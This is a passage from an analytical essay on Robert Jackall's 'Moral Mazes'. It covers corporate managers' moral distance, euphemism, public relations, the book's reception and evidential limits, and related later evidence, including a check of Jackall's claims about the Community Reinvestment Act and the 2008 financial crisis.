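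There is little reason to doubt Tucker's account, since he was describing his own behaviour and it did him no credit. He had also defied his foremen over race when that was unpopular, so his silence is hard to blame on a weak character. His silence fits Jackall's view that the setting matters. But the two situations differed in an important way, because the foremen worked under Tucker, whereas speaking about the process would have exposed his colleagues and his company.

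### Fifty people with skin cancer

Most senior managers are further from the harm than Tucker was. They rarely meet the workers they have dismissed or visit the towns their companies have left, as Jackall points out, and they rarely meet customers their products have injured. They also see problems more abstractly as they rise, because subordinates handle the details. When a company closes a plant, the supervisor there knows who is losing a job, while the division president may see only how much the closure will save.

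A high-ranking official at Covenant considered this question when discussing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which Alchemy produced. A disputed theory held that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which would cause skin cancer. He said that if the theory were correct and one knew that fifty specific people would get cancer because of CFCs, there would be no question: "You would just stop production." But he asked what one should do if one did not know the fifty people and it was not clear that CFCs were at fault, or entirely at fault.

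The official changed both how certain the harm is and whether the victims are known. Doubt about whether CFCs cause cancer is a legitimate reason to hesitate, since stopping production also has costs. Not knowing the victims is a much weaker reason, because if the theory is right, fifty people fall ill whether or not anyone knows their names. In practice the two tend to occur together. A company that sells to millions of strangers will almost never learn in advance whom it will harm, so a manager who waits for identified victims will almost always find a reason to continue.

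The same remark counts against the strongest version of Jackall's claim, that managers do not see most such issues as moral ones. This official saw the moral question and found it hard. Distance can also help people make necessary decisions. Jackall grants that it helps managers decide rationally, by impersonal criteria. A manager who knew every worker at a failing plant might keep it open until it had dragged down three others. Jackall objects that managers lose sight of the harm to people altogether.

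### Words that can be taken back

Managers' language adds to this distance. Textile managers called cotton dust an "air-borne particulate" and byssinosis, the lung disease workers get from breathing it, a "symptom complex". When a chemical plant discharged highly toxic hydrogen fluoride into a neighbouring community's air, managers called it a "release beyond the fence line". Jackall thinks such phrases calm the public and help managers deal coolly with matters that would otherwise upset them.

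Jackall says that when managers use euphemisms among themselves, they mostly do not mean to deceive each other, because an experienced manager can decode them. He lists phrases from performance appraisals with their probable meanings. "Exceptionally well qualified" means that the person has made no major blunders so far, and "strong adherence to principles" means that he is stubborn. Managers do sometimes misunderstand, however. One at Weft was fired in such indirect terms that he did not realise it until the next day.

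Jackall calls this language provisional. Managers speak vaguely so that they can reinterpret their words if circumstances change. They have good reason to, because someone they criticise may later become their boss. A subordinate who describes a problem vaguely also protects his boss, who can later deny having understood it. In private, with people they trust, the same managers are direct and often coarse, which suggests that their vagueness in public is a choice.

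Senior managers also need a skill Jackall calls adeptness at inconsistency. When Reagan's appointees tried to stop the Supreme Court from ruling on the cotton dust regulation, the shrewdest textile executives, who privately valued the rule, only pretended to be delighted. One manager described this as a game in which you say you won when you lost, or that something is safe when it may be dangerous. He said everyone knows it is nonsense, but to play well "you can't be disturbed by the game".

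### Images Inc. and the plausible story

Jackall studied a public relations firm, Images Inc., because people there shape public accounts of events for a living. He found that they thought much as corporate managers do but were more detached, since they wrote the scripts that managers performed. They used facts that anyone could check, but felt free to select and arrange them to suit the client. They judged the result by whether the intended audience would find it plausible, not by whether it was true in any larger sense.

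To take an invented example, a chemical company could announce after a leak that it has halved its accidents in five years and that nobody went to hospital. Both statements might be true, but a resident would still be misled if the company left out that this leak was the largest in the plant's history.

Public relations practitioners defended their work by saying that everybody tells stories, including journalists, and that the public reads the news mainly for entertainment. They argued that a public relations firm is therefore only one more advocate in the court of public opinion. This comparison is too generous, because in a real court the other side has a lawyer and a judge enforces rules of evidence, while people living near a chemical plant may hear only the company's account.

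Corporate managers need such stories because public opinion is one of the few forces that can stop them. They can ignore a subordinate's moral objection, but not angry customers or a hostile press. So when they ask whether a decision is right, they tend to ask how it will look. Jackall watched them work this out in what he calls rehearsals. First they try out many justifications, some as jokes. Then they settle on a few and attack them as a critic would, until one version seems convincing and the group feels comfortable with it.

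Jackall concedes that rehearsing justifications creates some accountability, because managers have to imagine what outsiders would object to. If they cannot think of a defence, they may drop the plan. But they can also keep the plan and change the justification, and after hearing a good one often enough, they may come to believe it themselves.

*Image Makers* (Jackall and Janice Hirota, 2000) extended Jackall's study of public relations to advertising and described the outlook of both trades as an "ethos of advocacy". Jackall later defined management in a way that makes shaping appearances an ordinary part of the job. In the 2006 interview, Laroche and Jackall distinguish substantive experts, whose skills create something of value, from interpretive experts, who use symbols to make that value publicly known. Managers coordinate the substantive experts and direct the interpretive ones.

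### A Calvinist world without a Calvinist God

*Moral Mazes* compares managers with Calvinists and argues that bureaucracy has stripped the managers' world of the old ethic's "comforting illusions". Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save, and they could trust that his judgement was final and in some sense just, even if they did not know what it was. A manager is judged by his bosses rather than God, and because they change with every reorganisation, he has to win their approval again and again. The Calvinist's God also commanded him to be honest whether or not he benefited. A manager may control himself as strictly as any Calvinist, but he has no such command to obey at work, so he can use his discipline for whatever his superiors want.

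*Protestant Residues in Corporate Ethics*, a review essay on the book, identifies seven Protestant motifs in Jackall's corporations and argues that bureaucracy has turned the religious values behind them into something quite different. It also calls bureaucracy a "decivilizing process" that makes people less spontaneous. These are the essay's interpretations, not the managers' own accounts of themselves. Still, the comparison with Protestantism helps explain why managers who attributed success to luck worked twelve to fourteen hours a day. They could not control the outcome, but they could control themselves, and they feared what would happen if they were not seen at their desks.

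Some managers settled into a comfortable post and stopped competing, and their companies tolerated them because somebody had to do the work. Others still cared about the work itself. The manager of one of Alchemy's largest and most troubled plants told Jackall that he sometimes woke in the night thinking about the plant, walked over, and wandered among the machines talking to the men. He loved the smell of the oil and grease, but he would have had to leave the plant to be promoted.

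## How was the book received, and how well does its evidence hold up?

The Association of American Publishers named *Moral Mazes* the most outstanding business and management book of 1988, and academic journals in several fields reviewed it. *Why do bad careers happen to good managers?* (Calhoun, 1989) is a four-page review in *Contemporary Sociology*. The business ethicist Thomas Donaldson reviewed the book for *Economics and Philosophy* in 1991.

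Before Oxford published *Moral Mazes*, the *International Journal of Politics, Culture and Society* printed excerpts from it, followed by reviews of the full manuscript. One of these reviews, *Protestant Residues in Corporate Ethics*, goes well beyond Jackall's argument. It claims that bureaucracy unsettles people's identities and breeds an ethos of death, which it explains with Freud's death instinct. It also uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the front stage, where people perform for an audience, and the backstage, where they drop the act. Goffman's distinction suits Jackall's material, since his managers were vague in public and blunt with people they trusted, but the death instinct is harder to connect with anything they told him.

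The publisher's blurbs, reproduced by the bookseller Powell's, include praise from reviewers in business ethics and law. Leonard Brooks, in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, advised every business student and aspiring manager to read the book. Geoffrey Hazard wrote in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that it revealed "the normative reality of the manager's world" better than any other study he had seen. Publishers choose blurbs to sell books, so these quotations don't show what doubts the reviewers had. Blurbs can also mislead readers about a book's contents. *Library Journal* praised the book for discussing practical solutions to ethical problems, but Jackall mostly describes corporate life and offers no programme for changing it.

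Kirkus Reviews (1988) was much less impressed. It called the book "longer on depth than breadth" and said its picture of executives was distorted. It also complained that Jackall drew sweeping conclusions from conversations at two companies, and it preferred William H. Whyte's *The Organization Man* and Rosabeth Moss Kanter's *Men and Women of the Corporation* as better balanced. The complaint about breadth is fair, although the review leaves out the public relations firm and the whistleblowers Jackall also studied. It is harder to assess whether his picture is distorted, because the review doesn't identify any finding he got wrong. Kanter's book is also an odd standard of breadth, since she too studied mainly one large company, to which she gave a false name.

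### A few companies under false names

A single company is enough to show that something can happen, such as Smith filling Alchemy's top posts with former associates. But Jackall's main question is what bureaucracy does to people's sense of right and wrong. To show cause, he would have needed to compare his managers with people in small family firms or partnerships, or with the same managers before they joined a corporation, and he did neither. If junior lawyers in a three-person practice also flatter the senior partner and keep quiet about awkward facts, a tall hierarchy can't be the only cause.

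Jackall also met many of his managers at a bad time. Covenant's new CEO was reorganising the company, and then a recession began. Managers who fear losing their jobs probably watch their bosses more closely than those who feel safe. But such upheaval was common in those years. An essay on corporate reform published in The American Prospect around 1990 cites an estimate that more than 300 large corporations dismissed or eased out 500,000 managers between 1984 and 1986.

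Jackall could study only the companies that let him in. The 36 that turned him away may have had more to hide, or they may have been ordinary companies where he knew nobody.

The false names make the book's evidence hard to check. Jackall probably needed them, because managers would hardly have discussed cover-ups if readers could identify their companies. But nobody can now search Alchemy's promotion files to see whether managers with patrons rose faster, or ask Noll for his side. Readers have to trust Jackall's notes and his choice of what to quote. Another sociologist with the same notes might have treated the manager who walked among his machines at night as typical, and written more favorably about managers.

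Some readers have vouched for the book from their own experience. A columnist in America's Network (1999), who had read it while working at the telephone company AT&T, found its account of credit and blame familiar. This adds a little support for the book's findings, because AT&T was in a different industry from Jackall's main companies, but people who don't recognise their employer in a book seldom write columns about it.

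### Flatter companies and women managers

By 2006 many companies had cut layers of management and described themselves as decentralised. In his interview with Laroche, Jackall said he had done no extensive fieldwork in such companies, so it was still an open question whether personal ties mattered as much there. From many conversations with people who worked in them, he thought the ties might matter even more. He also described a supposedly self-governing organisation of highly trained professionals that he had watched closely. Its CEO kept setting up committees, praised their reports and moved on to the next crisis, and most of the recommendations came to nothing. Jackall concluded that the committees hid the control of the CEO and his circle. This is a plausible account of one organisation, but much weaker evidence than his work at Alchemy.

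The essay in The American Prospect draws on a wider set of interviews, with about 190 middle managers in 14 large organisations, including AT&T, General Motors and Dow Chemical. Many now worked for several bosses at once, on task forces whose membership kept changing. This would weaken the fealty Jackall describes, because a subordinate with several bosses can't take all his cues from one of them.

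The companies also differed. At a medium-sized manufacturer, only two levels of management separated the CEO from the shop floor. Workers there argued with engineers about production and often won, and an employee said that people openly admitted when their systems fell short. The drawback of this openness was that decisions often didn't stick. A manager at General Electric described a company much more like Covenant, where senior management could give a person huge resources but "the power base can be taken away from you at any moment". These accounts come from interviews, and people may praise a new system partly because their bosses are enthusiastic about it. Still, the accounts make it unlikely that all large companies work like Alchemy.

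Jackall told Laroche that there was little data about female managers in large industrial corporations. His own field sites had almost entirely male hierarchies. He said women in publishing, public relations and advertising behaved just as the managers in *Moral Mazes* did, and for public relations and advertising this claim is based on his own long research. He also accused women in universities of cronyism and bloc voting, particularly in disputes over gender studies, but he based this on what he had seen of academic life, not on a comparable study. Even if women behave the same way as male managers, they may not get the same results, given how harshly the men Jackall studied judged them.

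### Surveys and promotion records

Researchers using other methods have found good support for Jackall's account of short-term thinking. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. They found that 78 per cent would give up economic value to keep reported earnings smooth. In a January 2005 version, they reported that most managers would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing analysts' earnings forecasts for that quarter.

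According to Duke's Fuqua School of Business, in *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, the researchers were surprised that the executives admitted to changing what the business did instead of adjusting the accounts. Graham and colleagues concluded that managers would rather take actions that might harm the company later than use accounting choices that the rules allow. Milking a plant is one such action.

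The survey, from late 2003, also has weaknesses. Executives who say they would give up value may mean a little or a lot. They were also answering two years after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, when few people would have wanted to admit to creative bookkeeping. And they were worried about the stock market, not, like Jackall's plant manager, about a boss who phoned every three hours. The results support Jackall on how short managers' horizons are, but don't show whether managers escape the consequences by changing jobs.

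The evidence from promotion records is more mixed. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue, in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), studied sales workers at 131 firms and found that firms put heavy weight on current sales when choosing managers, even at the expense of traits that better predicted who would manage well. This counts against reading Jackall as saying that results hardly matter. But these workers were moving into management from sales jobs, far below the grade at which Alchemy's managers stopped treating competence as decisive. Sales was also one of the fields in which Jackall's managers tended to believe in merit. The study does not test his claim about the upper grades, which would be harder to test because a division president's results depend on the work of thousands of people.

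### The anniversary edition and codes of ethics

Oxford University Press (2009) announced a twentieth-anniversary edition for November of that year, and the book is dated 2010. Its main addition is an afterword that links the book's themes to the 2008 financial crisis. Jackall presented a version of the afterword at a seminar in Paris in March 2009. The text from the seminar, "Moral Mazes Redux", is shorter than the afterword, so their content may differ.

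The new edition also answers critics who believed that codes of conduct had restored the influence of ethical principles in companies. Gabriel Henriques summarises the reply in a 2012 review for a Portuguese journal. After the Wall Street scandals of the 1980s, an ethics industry grew up that wrote codes for companies and tried to convince lawmakers and regulators that business could regulate itself. Yet Enron had an elaborate, well-publicised code long before it collapsed, and so did the firms behind the crisis of 2008. In his interview with Laroche, Jackall had called this industry "Ethics Incorporated" and said it provided a lot of work for underemployed moral philosophers.

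Jackall explained Enron's collapse in the same way as the milking of a plant. Its managers were under pressure to produce quick returns and did not have to answer for the long-term consequences, so they took the money. He thought that anyone with inside knowledge knew or should have known that something was badly wrong, but a young journalist, Bethany McLean, was the one who pointed out that the numbers did not add up. Jackall had done no fieldwork at Enron, so this is his interpretation of a public scandal.

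Enron shows that a code doesn't guarantee decent conduct, but not that codes are useless. Jackall says that virtually every other major corporation had one too. Most of them did not collapse in fraud, so knowing that a company has a code tells us little about how it behaves. A better test would compare what happens to employees like Brady at companies that enforce their codes and at companies that don't. In 2009 Jackall allowed that leaders can impose standards through effort and authority, and that these sometimes become established, though he thought most last only as long as the leader does.

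### From plant managers to bankers

In "Redux", Jackall applies the idea of organized irresponsibility to investment bankers. In his account, they bet other people's money for short-term returns and their peers' admiration while hedging their own risks. They paid themselves enormous sums even while their firms were failing. When the market crashed, they asked taxpayers for a rescue and for bonuses, claiming that only they had the expertise to repair the system.

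The official inquiry into the crisis, by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, reached some similar conclusions in 2011. It found that pay systems, from the boardroom down to the mortgage broker, had too often rewarded short-term gains without regard to long-term consequences. It also found executives as distant from details as those Jackall had met in the 1980s. Senior managers at the insurer AIG did not know the terms of the company's own derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). Citigroup's CEO told the Commission that even an enormous holding of top-rated mortgage bonds would not have caught his attention.

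This is independent evidence that people in finance could take large risks without having to answer for them, but it is weaker evidence that bureaucracy was the reason. The essay in The American Prospect had described investment banking as coming close to replacing hierarchy with internal competition, and had noted that such firms tended strongly toward short-term, opportunistic thinking. If firms with relatively little hierarchy have the same fault, pay and the ease of changing jobs may explain it better than hierarchy does. The Commission also blamed weak regulation and excessive borrowing, which Jackall's fieldwork could not have revealed.

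Much of the rest of "Redux" is political opinion. Jackall says that illegal immigrants place enormous burdens on schools and hospitals, that some intellectuals are committed to destroying the Western tradition, and that big-city mayors surrender the streets to drug dealers for fear of seeming unprogressive. He presents several of these as further cases of organized irresponsibility, but nothing he learned from managers at Weft or Alchemy bears on these claims.

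### The claim about lending to minority borrowers

One of Jackall's political claims can be checked. He writes that the Clinton administration pressed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, to enforce the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977. He says this led to quotas for loans to minority borrowers, and that banks had to lower their standards to meet them and eventually lent to people with no proof of income or assets. He adds that George W. Bush continued the policy and that it helped inflate house prices.

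This account merges two separate policies. Bhutta and Ringo (2015), in *Assessing the Community Reinvestment Act's Role in the Financial Crisis*, explain that the Act applies only to banks with insured deposits and is enforced by federal bank regulators. It encourages banks to lend in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods where they have branches, but sets no minimum targets. Fannie and Freddie had separate numerical goals, which came out of a 1992 reform and did cover minority households. Jackall's word "quotas" could describe those goals but not the Act.

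The Act also had little to do with the riskiest loans. Bhutta and Ringo, economists at the Federal Reserve, cite research showing that only 6 per cent of higher-priced mortgages in 2005 and 2006 were loans that banks made to lower-income borrowers or neighbourhoods in the areas the Act covers. Borrowers who took out such loans in 2006 fell behind on payments less than half as often as borrowers in lower-income neighbourhoods generally. Other studies found almost the same default rates in neighbourhoods just inside and just outside the Act's income limit, which is hard to explain if the Act was pushing banks into bad loans.

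Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, however, found that banks approved more mortgages around the time of their examinations under the Act, and that delinquency on these loans was up to two percentage points higher. But Bhutta and Ringo note that examiners look at lending from well before the examination, so a bank gains little by lending more at the last moment. Lending to richer borrowers also rose at the same time, which suggests another cause.

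The Inquiry Commission largely rejected this part of Jackall's account. In an opinion piece in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, members of the Commission wrote that nine of its ten commissioners did not consider the Act a significant factor. The Commission was more critical of Fannie and Freddie. According to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*, it found that they contributed to the crisis but were not its main cause, and that they followed Wall Street into subprime lending (mortgages for borrowers with poor credit). Peter Wallison dissented and called government housing policy the indispensable cause. Jackall's claim is closer to this dissent, although he also puts heavy blame on the bankers.

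The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gives a different reason for Fannie Mae's behaviour. It says Fannie bought more risky loans as the market peaked because it wanted market share, profits and bonuses. Jackall's own account of managers would have led him to expect these motives.

### Later readers

The book later found an audience among programmers and activists. Aaron Swartz, a programmer who campaigned for free access to information, counted it among his favourite books. In "The Banality of Systemic Evil", a 2013 article in the *New York Times*, the philosopher Peter Ludlow used Jackall's account of corporate life to explain why Edward Snowden leaked American intelligence secrets. Like Brady, Snowden acted on principles that the people around him had learned to set aside at work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Immoral Mazes*, a series of 17 essays that takes the book as its starting point, covers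 how to recognise organisations like those Jackall describes, how to escape from them and how doomed large organisations are.

Some readers of these essays objected that the patterns belong to large bureaucracies and seldom appear in small start-ups, where everyone can see what everyone else is doing. Others replied that large organisations also vary, and that most still do their jobs reasonably well. Jackall would probably have agreed in part with the point about start-ups, since he wrote in 2009 that larger organisations have more thorough and more frequent shake-ups. But he studied only big companies at length, so he could not say at what size the patterns begin. The objection is therefore little reassurance for a growing company, which may add the layers of management Jackall described as it hires.
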